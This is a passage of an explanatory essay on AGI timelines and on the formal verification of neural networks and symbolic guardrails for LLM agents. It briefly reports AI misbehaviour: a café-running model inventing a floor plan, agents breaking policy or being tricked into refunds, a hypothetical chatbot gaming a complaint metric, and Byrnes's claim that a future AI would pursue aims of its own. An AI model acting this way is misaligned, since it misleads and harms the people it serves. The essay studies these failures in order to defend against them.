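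How much AI can help with the search is also disputed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, agrees with Marcus that LLMs won't reach AGI, though he doesn't think the missing piece is specifically symbolic. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects LLMs to help find the next paradigm only as other research software does. He used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can stay open for a long time despite a million-dollar prize and still have a simple answer. Seventeen months later, Alpöge proved it with Claude's help, so the example now counts against Byrnes's modest view of LLMs as research tools.

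No proof checker can certify a new theory of learning, so researchers have to build a version and see what it does. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes some evidence from Anthropic on how well AI chooses research directions. In cases where Anthropic's researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, the company found that its model Mythos would have suggested a better direction 64% of the time, compared with 20% where they thought they had chosen well. AI models judged which direction was better, and the results date from the first half of the year. They suggest that AI can shorten the search by steering researchers away from dead ends, which is a lesser ability than coming up with the missing idea.

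### From an idea to a working system

The transformer appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT, its first big commercial success, came five years later. Alexander argues that companies spent most of this time scaling up, and that they won't have to repeat this for the next paradigm because the data centres already exist. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading companies try out proposals they already have.

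That seems right if one of the proposals works. But if the new-ideas claim is right, nobody yet has a design that works, so the companies could try every proposal and find that none does. Existing hardware may also suit a new method badly. AI chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers but much worse at running code with many branches, which many symbolic methods consist of. This is only a guess, but I'd put T(scale) at a few years rather than five or more.

 

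The reliability claim matters most for deployment. The nonprofit evaluator METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human professional would need. Its main figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes about a third of tasks of that length, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts can get the middle third done, provided someone can recognise a success, but an employer still needs staff for the tasks the model never completes.

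Models do worse at messier jobs. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put a model in charge of a café in Stockholm. The model hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also made up the floor plan in an application for outdoor seating, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. As Wiblin notes, most new cafés run by people fail too. If such erratic performance persists, it could add years to T(deployment).

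### What confidence in the critique implies

Nobody should be certain that the new-ideas claim is true, and the remaining doubt has a large effect on timelines. Suppose that AGI by 2032 has a probability of 0.15 if the claim is true and 0.70 if it is false. Both numbers are invented for illustration. If c is one's confidence in the claim, the overall probability is

P(AGI by 2032) = 0.15c + 0.70(1 − c)

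This comes to 0.12 + 0.14 = 26% with 80% confidence, and 0.075 + 0.35 = 42.5% with 50% confidence.

So on these inputs, someone who is 80% confident that Marcus is right should still give AGI by 2032 about one chance in four. More than half of that chance (0.14 out of 0.26) comes from the possibility that he is wrong. Even if the chance of AGI by 2032 were only 5% given that he is right, the overall chance would still be 18%.

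Confidence in the hybrid claim doesn't belong in this formula, because a person can be certain that AGI will need symbolic components and still keep the full 70% if they think those components already exist.

### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different things. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forecast in an interview with The Wall Street Journal Magazine that AGI would arrive as early as 2028, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports his definition of AGI. Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, gives "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The largest survey cited here, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters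 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers both experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

| Forecaster | Date | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years |
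| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research and development | Plausible in 2028, but the mid-2030s remain a real possibility |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
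| Byrnes | June 2025 | Superintelligence from a new paradigm | Probably 5 to 25 years |

Marcus's statements are harder to put in a table. In October 2025, *the last few months have been devastating* (Marcus, 2025) called anyone who expected the current paradigm to be close to AGI "delusional". In December 2026, he told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. That prediction contradicts Legg's expectation, if they mean the same thing by AGI, but is compatible with Hassabis's. Hassabis also thinks DeepMind has technical limits left to overcome, so someone can believe that something is missing without expecting a long wait.

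The panel's definition is by far the most demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This includes much of T(deployment). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, although medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

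These dates may be too late. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had been among the most pessimistic, while experts did somewhat better but still predicted progress that was too slow. In another example, from the 2026 survey, panelists predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed three weeks later.

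But these misses mostly involve tasks with clear right answers, where AI improves fastest, so they are weaker evidence about progress across every occupation in the economy. Forecasters also react strongly to recent news, so none of these medians is a precise measurement. FutureSearch (2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two well-known AI forecasters, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026.

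The most confident skeptical forecast, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025, put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%. The author was more than 95% confident in that judgement, arguing that scaling was running out, that LLMs couldn't cope with real novelty, and that even a paradigm discovered soon would need more than seven years to become AGI.

The evidence for the second point is out of date. The author suggested asking an LLM for a new scientific discovery or making it play a game it had never seen, and agreed in the discussion that producing new proofs from the mathematical literature would count as a novel idea. AI has since done all of this. The third point is stronger. One commenter observed that in 2018 nobody would have believed what LLMs could do seven years later. The author answered that LLMs still weren't AGI after seven years, and that even optimists expected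 them to need another two to seven. By that reckoning, a new paradigm would take 9 to 14 years to reach AGI, unless existing hardware and software speed this up.

The 0.1% figure is too low in any case, given the author's own doubt. Suppose the remaining 5% of confidence goes to views on which AGI by 2032 has an average probability of just 10%, which is also an invented number. The total is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.6%, six times the stated maximum.

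### Could a late breakthrough be more dangerous?

Byrnes thinks AGI would be better later than sooner, other things equal. But he expects the next paradigm to arrive with almost no warning, so a longer wait may not be safer.

1. The human brain shows that a much better learning algorithm exists. The cortex is a fairly uniform structure, its design fits in a small genome, and it has learned farming, science and rocketry without modification.
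2. Such an algorithm would need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run an AI with human-level ability.
3. Once it did anything impressive, it would be nearly finished. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing. A system that has to work things out for itself would look unimpressive for a long time, and whatever let it reach human level would soon take it further.
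4. The step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every domain, would therefore take between zero and two years, and perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.

If he's right, the world would have no period of widespread use in which to learn from small accidents. Tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, so monitoring the largest data centres would help only a little. The second post in the series argues that this kind of AI would be badly misaligned, pursuing aims of its own with no concern for people, unless someone first makes a conceptual breakthrough in safety.

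The argument depends heavily on the second step, which Byrnes says openly he isn't defending in that post. A milder version assumes much less. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which cost about $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as much. If the estimate is anywhere near correct, many laboratories can already afford experiments at the scale of a human brain. They lack the algorithm, and the hardware to run it gets cheaper with each year of delay.

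A reply beneath *Foom & Doom 1* disputes that progress would be so abrupt. The commenter expects weaker, less efficient versions of the new paradigm to come first and developers to combine them with LLMs, which would tie the new method into existing trends. On this view, someone with a large cluster would train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple core idea doesn't guarantee quick progress either. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet getting this far took many years of work.

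The two sides also read the history of the board game Go differently. Byrnes cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing itself, which he says took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little to go far beyond it. According to the reply, going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take an estimated 30 to 300 times more computation, and Go and chess programs in general took many years to pass through the range of human skill.

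I find the reply more convincing on the main point, because developers have a strong incentive to use a half-working method alongside LLMs if it gives them an advantage.

 

How sudden the change would be also depends on what the missing idea is. No one could build a system that needs the large store of knowledge in Marcus's 2020 programme in a week on a single graphics card. But LLMs could now write much of that knowledge in a formal language, which Cyc's staff had to do by hand. A symbolic breakthrough that turned LLM output into reliable world models could spread very quickly, because LLMs are already widely used.

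Years before the breakthrough are therefore a different resource from years after it. If the new-ideas claim is right, there will be more years before the breakthrough but not necessarily more after it, and abundant hardware may leave fewer.

### Using the extra years

Longer timelines favour work that takes years to produce results. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 will finish in about 2032. On the invented inputs above, the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then is 74% for someone with 80% confidence in the new-ideas claim, and 57.5% for someone with 50%. Those are good odds for training people, for basic research on questions such as how a learning system acquires its goals, and for building institutions. A government needs more than two years to pass a law, staff an agency, and find and fix the law's flaws.

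The late-breakthrough argument affects what those institutions should prepare for. Rules that apply only to LLMs, or only to the largest training runs, could miss a new paradigm. If the reply to Byrnes is right that the first dangerous versions will need a large cluster, oversight of data centres keeps much of its value. If Byrnes is right, most of the useful preparation is technical, and researchers have to do it while the new paradigm still looks like a curiosity. He recommends working on alignment and on protocols for testing AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't affect the outside world.

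Byrnes also warns that researchers who want to replace LLMs often describe their work as making AI more robust, controllable or interpretable, and can present themselves as allies of people who fear LLMs. They may be sincere, but if AGI does require new ideas, whoever supplies the missing ones also ends the delay. The warning applies directly to the symbolic critique, because funding neurosymbolic research as a safety measure could use up the time that the critique seemed to offer.

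None of this justifies delaying safety work. Byrnes points out that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for infrastructure, climate change and their own retirement. Wiblin thinks that even 2036 would leave very little time for society to absorb a change of this size. Someone with 80% confidence in the critique still has to prepare for that one-in-four chance, which calls for some work that produces results within a few years.

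### Which LLM safety work would carry over?

If AGI needs another architecture, some of today's safety research will lose much of its long-term value, though it may still be worth doing for the systems people use now. Methods that depend on a system's internals are more likely to lose value than those that don't.

Methods that control a system from outside should carry over best, because they act on what an AI does, however it reaches its decisions. These include sandboxes, limits on access to networks and money, emergency shutdown procedures, symbolic guardrails, incident reporting and independent audits. They would need strengthening for a more capable system, but they wouldn't have to be rebuilt from scratch.

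Tests for dangerous abilities would partly carry over, since a task that measures whether an AI can break into a computer network works for any architecture. But a failed test would be harder to interpret if, as Byrnes expects, the next paradigm learns continuously. A system might fail a test on Monday and work out the answer later in the week. Testers would have to repeat their measurements throughout a system's use, and estimate what it could learn as well as what it can do.

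Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes from its internal activity. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning, even if it isn't an LLM. If he is right, general methods for finding concepts in a network's activity would still be useful, but detailed maps of particular transformers would not. Research on reward design would matter for any system that learns from rewards, including the brain-like kind that Byrnes expects, but not for one whose goals engineers write down explicitly.

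The safety work least likely to carry over to a new architecture relies on LLMs learning from human text and reasoning in it. This includes training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, defending it against cleverly worded prompts, and reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. A new architecture might not think in words. It might also keep a symbolic record that is easier to check than English, but researchers would need new tools to check it.

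How much of the safety work on LLMs remains useful therefore depends partly on who is right about abruptness. If developers build the next paradigm on top of LLMs, as the reply to Byrnes predicts, the LLM inside the new system will still need refusals, monitoring and defences against hostile prompts. If the new paradigm replaces LLMs outright, most of that work will no longer be useful.

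## What can be proved about a system that combines neural networks with symbolic parts?

Future AI systems might be easier to check if they contain more symbolic machinery. Anyone can read the rule "if tower A is taller than tower B, and B is taller than tower C, then A is taller than C", test it on its own, and prove what follows from it for any number of towers. A network that has learned to compare towers from pictures contains no explicit rule like this. Its answer depends on millions or billions of weights acting together, and a single weight usually means nothing by itself.

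d'Avila Garcez hopes to get the rules out. On this plan, developers train a network a little, extract rules that describe what it has learned, reason about the rules formally, and train the results back into a more compact network. The extraction is the weak point, since the rules only approximate the network. If the two agree on 98% of inputs, a proof about the rules covers nothing in the other 2%. d'Avila Garcez concedes that extracting knowledge from something as large as an LLM is "a daunting task, if not impossible".

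Developers who want a guarantee about an LLM-based system today can try to prove something about the network as it is, or they can surround it with symbolic parts and prove something about those.

### Proving something about the network itself

Write f for the function that the network computes, X for a set of inputs, and S for the set of outputs that count as safe. The statement to prove is

f(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ X

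*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verification tools usually look for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside S. A tool disproves the statement by finding a counterexample and proves it by showing that none can exist.

Testing can't settle this because there are too many inputs to try. For an image classifier, X is usually the set of all images that differ very slightly from a given one, and the property is that they all get the same label. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ versions of the image, and a verification tool has to deal with all of them together.

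It does so by passing ranges through the layers instead of single numbers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a tiny example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Suppose the output is safe if z is at most 3.

1. Each of y₁ and y₂ must lie between −2 and 2.
2. Adding the two ranges puts z between −4 and 4.
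3. That range goes above 3, so the tool can't prove that the output is safe.

But it is safe, because substituting gives z = 2x₁, which never exceeds 2. The range came out too wide because y₁ and y₂ can't both be 2 at once. y₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and y₂ only when x₂ is −1. A better method, CROWN, writes its bounds as formulas in the original inputs, so the x₂ terms cancel.

Real networks are harder because they apply a non-linear function between layers. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. If a unit's input can be anywhere from l (negative) to u (positive), CROWN encloses this bent function between straight lines. The upper line is

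ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the line allows an output of 0.5 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. When the final bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tool splits the problem into one case where x is negative and another where it isn't. ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the bounds get tighter. Splitting on n units can produce 2ⁿ cases.

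This makes computing time rise steeply with network size. ACAS Xu is a family of small networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Good bounds settle huge numbers of cases at once, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

Depth makes the bounds worse too. To spread the work over two graphics processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's bounds with plain ranges, and the results were off by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between scale and completeness. Fast tools sometimes return "unknown", while tools that keep splitting the problem until they reach a definite answer often run out of time.

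### How large a network can the tools handle?

Researchers compare neural network verification tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

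That is an impressive record on networks that are mostly small by today's standards. These are some of them:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The turning advice obeys stated rules over ranges of five flight variables |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every colour value shifts by up to 1/255 |
| Two CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the image |
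| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

VGG-16 was the largest network in the 2026 competition, but it accounted for only 18 problems. Changing one pixel is also a far easier case than changing them all. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University first proposed the VGG-16 benchmark in 2022 to push the tools towards bigger networks.

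The vision transformers are more relevant to LLMs because they share a basic design. Their makers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. An LLM with a trillion parameters is about 13 million times larger than these models. The number of inputs also matters. The competition included networks with 67 million parameters but only two inputs, whereas an LLM's input may be a whole book.

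Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier built to tolerate shifts of up to 2/255 in every colour value. It labelled 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would keep the correct label under every such shift. For a version built to tolerate shifts of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

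A more practical use of these tools is to verify a small network that screens the inputs of a large one. One set of problems in the competition uses networks with about 4,000 parameters, including one that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns the user's sentence into 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The tool then tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer for every point in a box that includes the points for many rewordings of the sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

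Verification tools have bugs. Eight of the thirteen in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported, and the winner gave one. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check. Nobody can verify LLMs, but they can already help build verification tools. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had no answers counted as wrong or unsupported, and its makers wrote it in two months with Claude Code.

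### Where else a guarantee can come from

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places systems on a spectrum by how firmly their design ensures that they meet a stated requirement. (RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning.) At the weak end are networks trained with no requirement in mind, which have to be tested from outside. At the strong end are systems whose design makes a violation impossible.

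Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for an online shop, and no refund r may exceed the order's value v. Testing the agent on past conversations would only give a rough estimate of how often it breaks this rule.

The mildest way to impose the rule is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ · max(0, r − v)

Here λ sets how much the rule counts. For an order worth $80, a refund of $100 adds 20λ to the loss, while a refund of $80 adds nothing. Training with this penalty makes excessive refunds rarer, but the network can still learn to break the rule wherever doing so lowers the task loss by more than the penalty.

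A constraint in the output layer is stricter. The network gives each possible output a probability, and a "shield" layer sets the probability of every forbidden output to zero and scales up the rest. For example, suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to refunds of $40, $80 and $120. If a $120 refund is forbidden, the shield removes it, and the other two probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6. Developers use the same technique to make LLMs follow a grammar. It can guarantee that every refund request contains an order number and an amount in the right format, but not that the customer has returned the goods.

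A symbolic guardrail checks each complete action the agent proposes before the harness carries it out. For example, if the agent proposes a refund, ordinary code compares it with the order record, and the harness issues the refund only if it passes. Developers don't need to change the network or have access to its probabilities.

The strongest option is to build the requirement into the architecture. Let the network produce any number s, and let a fixed final step compute

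r = v · σ(s)

where σ squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1. No setting of the weights can then produce a refund above v. Chiatti and colleagues give examples from physics, such as networks whose structure forces them to obey conservation laws. They also count AlphaProof as having strong assurances by design, because Lean checks its proofs. This guarantee covers the proofs that come out. It doesn't guarantee that the system will find one.

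Most of these methods assume that blocking an action is harmless, which may be true when a shop refuses a refund but not when a drone stops flying. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend pairing the learned controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. A monitor switches to the simpler controller when it detects unsafe behaviour in the learned one. They prefer this to verifying a large model directly, which they consider severely limited by scale and by the difficulty of writing the specification.

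Robots can also check their plans before they move. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) describes a robot that has to drive a small screw into an aluminium part. The robot gets the part's material from the design files and looks up the maximum torque, 0.6 newton metres, in a table. The planner outputs only plans that respect this limit, and the robot stops tightening if the torque climbs too steeply, which suggests crossed threads. The proof that the plan is safe assumes that the facts it uses are correct, but some of them come from a vision model, which in this example assigns only 70% confidence to the screw's thread size.

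### What exactly does the refund check guarantee?

The guardrail version of the refund rule is the easiest to add to an existing LLM. The agent has no power to pay anyone. It can only call a function, which works like this:

1. The function receives an order number and an amount r from the agent.
2. It looks up the order's value v in the shop's database.
3. If r is greater than v, or isn't positive, it refuses and sends the agent the reason.
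4. Otherwise, it pays r to the customer.

The proof takes two lines. Payment happens only in step 4, and the function reaches step 4 only if r is positive and no greater than v. So

0 < r ≤ v for every refund paid, whatever the network f and whatever the conversation x

Direct verification requires tracing the effect of one particular network's weights. This proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds even for a network with a trillion of them. It also holds if the shop switches to a different LLM or a customer persuades the LLM to output something absurd.

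This also holds whether or not general intelligence needs symbol manipulation. The critics are right that explicit rules are easier to verify, but here the benefit comes from adding an external rule to an ordinary LLM, which requires no new kind of AI. A system that reasons mainly with symbols would have a further advantage only if its developers could prove something useful about that reasoning.

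The proof holds only if the agent has no other way to make payments or change order records, the records are correct, and the code runs as written. Even then, the guarantee is narrow, as a few cases involving an $80 order show.

| What the agent does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Requests a refund of $60 | The shop pays $60 |
| Requests $800 because a customer has tricked it | The function refuses |
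| Requests $80 for goods that the customer has kept | The shop pays $80 |
| Requests $80 twice | The shop pays $160 |
| Tells the customer that $800 is on its way | The shop pays nothing, but the customer has a false promise |

To prevent the double payment, the function has to keep a total R of earlier refunds on the same order and require that

r + R ≤ v

It also has to handle requests for the same order one at a time, since two simultaneous requests could both be checked while R is still zero. With these additions, the shop's total refunds can never exceed its total sales, but the agent could still refund every order the shop has ever taken. Capping refunds at $5,000 a day would limit the daily loss to that amount. Each guarantee prevents only what its rule forbids, and choosing the right rules is a separate problem.

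### How many rules can code enforce?

Refund limits are unusually easy to write as code. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of AI agents. In 61% of them, the agent receives no safety requirements and has to rely on common sense. In another 24%, it receives only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with no definition of the term. Only seven of the 80 include requirements precise enough to verify.

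The researchers, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, then went through the requirements for three agents: an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so the researchers had LLMs write one. After removing items that weren't requirements on the agent, they had 126 left and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. For 88 of these, simple checks were enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the person who wants to cancel it. The other five needed more elaborate methods that track the order of actions or the flow of information.

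The requirements that code couldn't enforce were mostly about tone, made-up information, following a procedure, or judgement. For instance, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could instead enforce a cruder rule that blocks all compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation".

Finally, Hong and colleagues ran the agents with and without guardrails. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt.

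| Test | Model | Tasks | Share of tasks with a violation, without guardrails | Tasks completed, without and with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36%, 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68%, 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59%, 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59%, 67% |
| Medical records, with a user who tries to cause a violation | GPT-5 | 50 | 62% | Not measured |

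The violation rates cover only rules that code can enforce. On the medical tasks, they rose to 39% for ordinary users and 78% for hostile ones when the agent had to write its own database requests instead of using purpose-built tools.

The violation rate with guardrails was necessarily zero, because the guardrails block these violations by construction, just as the refund function does. The more informative result is that they didn't make the agents less useful. Completion rates rose in every comparison, although the gains on the airline tasks could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps because it identifies the rule the agent was about to break, so the agent can try something else.

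The violation rates are probably out of date. On the airline tasks, they fell from 52% to 20% between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since. The guardrails are still useful because a better model only makes violations rarer, and a company that could lose its patient database in a single incident needs to rule out the action that would cause it.

A more serious limit of the 74% figure is that it comes from agents with narrow jobs. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents stated verifiable rules for the agent as a whole. The airline's agent has 16 tools, so its developers can go through them one at a time and decide what each must never do. Developers can't do this for an agent that can run any program and visit any website. Guardrails of this kind are therefore least complete for general systems, which are the ones the argument about AGI is about.

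### When the guarantee is only a probability

In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) try to check plans for vehicles and robots against rules that exist only in ordinary language. Their system learns from examples whose correct verdicts come from a model checker, a program that proves whether a plan satisfies a logical formula.

1. An LLM reads a plan and a rule, decides whether the plan complies, and writes down its reasons.
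2. For the training examples, the researchers also have the rule in formal logic, so the model checker can show whether the LLM was right.
3. A small network learns to turn each plan, together with the LLM's reasons, into a point in space. Correct verdicts end up in one cluster and mistakes in another.
4. When a new plan arrives with a rule that nobody has formalised, the system measures the distance from its point to the nearest cluster's centre. It converts this distance into a probability that the verdict is right.

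Yang and colleagues confusingly call a plan "safe" if the LLM's verdict matches the model checker's, even when both find that the plan breaks the rule. RepV predicted compliance with more than 90% accuracy in all four of their settings, which included simulated driving and flight.

They describe the result as a "probabilistic guarantee", meaning a calibrated estimate. The refund rule holds however many refunds are processed, but the chance that every verdict is right falls as the number of verdicts grows. If each verdict is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability that n verdicts are all right is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this is 37% for 100 verdicts and 0.004% for 1,000.

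The estimate also assumes that future plans resemble the ones the researchers used for calibration, whereas the refund check requires no assumptions about the customers. An unfamiliar environment could break the estimate's assumption, and so could an opponent who seeks out plans that the system misjudges.

Still, developers can at least try a method like RepV on the rule about compensation, which no simple check captures. Hong and colleagues recommend that developers enforce whatever they can in code and use learned checks for critical requirements that remain. Fairly few rules remain for an airline's agent, but for an agent that does any job a person could do on a computer, the remainder may include most of the rules that matter.

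## Where do such proofs fall short?

### Writing down "does no harm"

A proof covers only what its specification mentions, and the rule people would most like to impose on a general AI system is that it does no harm. Nobody has yet written that rule in a form that a program can check. Suppose a medical chatbot can recommend an operation to a patient who has a 10% chance of dying within a year without treatment and a 1% chance with it. Here are three ways to write the rule:

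1. *No advice may ever lead to a death.* This forbids the operation, along with much of medicine.
2. *No advice may raise the chance of death above what it would be without treatment.* This allows the operation, but also a worse one with a 9% risk.
3. *The advice must carry the lowest risk of death of all the options.* This forbids the worse operation, but it also overrules a patient who would accept slightly more risk in return for less pain.

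All three are precise, but none of them means "does no harm". They also depend on probabilities, so a proof that the chatbot obeys them is only as reliable as the medical model that supplies those probabilities.

Even advocates of formal guarantees take this problem seriously. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract a network's beliefs. They could also use a simpler measure that usually goes along with harm, such as the number of complaints. But a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). For example, a chatbot could reduce complaints by making it harder to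 complain.

However, proving that a system meets a specification can be worthwhile even if the specification doesn't capture harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Writing the rule for a whole system, rather than one component, also helps. Engineers can define a collision in logic, even though they can't define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them give different results.

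Someone still has to confirm that the specification describes what they want. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, thinks this person will often be the weakest link. He describes Astrogator, a tool that compares LLM-written code with a formal query the user has approved. If that query doesn't capture what the user wants, the tool will verify the wrong program. In a test on 1,260 programs, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct ones and caught 92% of the incorrect ones. The user has to sort out the rest, but programmers who let an LLM write their code tend to accept every change it proposes.

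### When the symbols mean the wrong thing

The refund function could look up an order's value in a database. A car has no database of the pedestrians in front of it, so a network has to turn camera images into the symbols that the car's rules use, and the network can get those symbols wrong.

Some of these errors are ordinary misperceptions. In the screw-fastening example of Wickramarachchi and colleagues, the vision model outputs six facts about the screw, the hole and the tool, with confidence ranging from 65% to 93%. If those figures were accurate and the errors independent, all six would be right only 28% of the time. Each fact keeps its confidence score, so the planner can avoid relying on doubtful ones, but this doesn't help when a network is confidently and systematically wrong.

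That can happen through a reasoning shortcut, in which a system obeys its logical rules and gives the right answers although its concepts mean the wrong things. Marconato, Vergari and Teso (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analysed the problem systematically and concluded that it cast doubt on the trustworthiness of existing neurosymbolic systems. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a small example. A network assigns a number to each picture of a handwritten digit, and a fixed rule adds the numbers. The training set has only two examples: pictures of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The individual digits have no labels.

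| Picture | Intended reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The shortcut gives 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so it scores perfectly in training. But when the system is shown a 2 and a 5, it answers 10. The addition is always correct, so a proof that the output equals the sum of the two recognised numbers would still be valid.

It's easy to count how many readings fit the training data. If each picture can stand for any number from 0 to 9, there are ten ways to make 9 from the first pair and six ways to make 5 from the second, which gives 10 × 6 = 60 readings. Only one is correct. Extra information removes some of the others:

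| What the labels give | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The sums | 60 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums, the products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The sums, including two more examples (5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8) | 1 |

A network that swaps 4 with 5 still gets both the sum and the product right, so Marconato and colleagues are not quite right that sums and products together leave only the intended reading. Their mistake shows how easily even specialists can overlook a shortcut.

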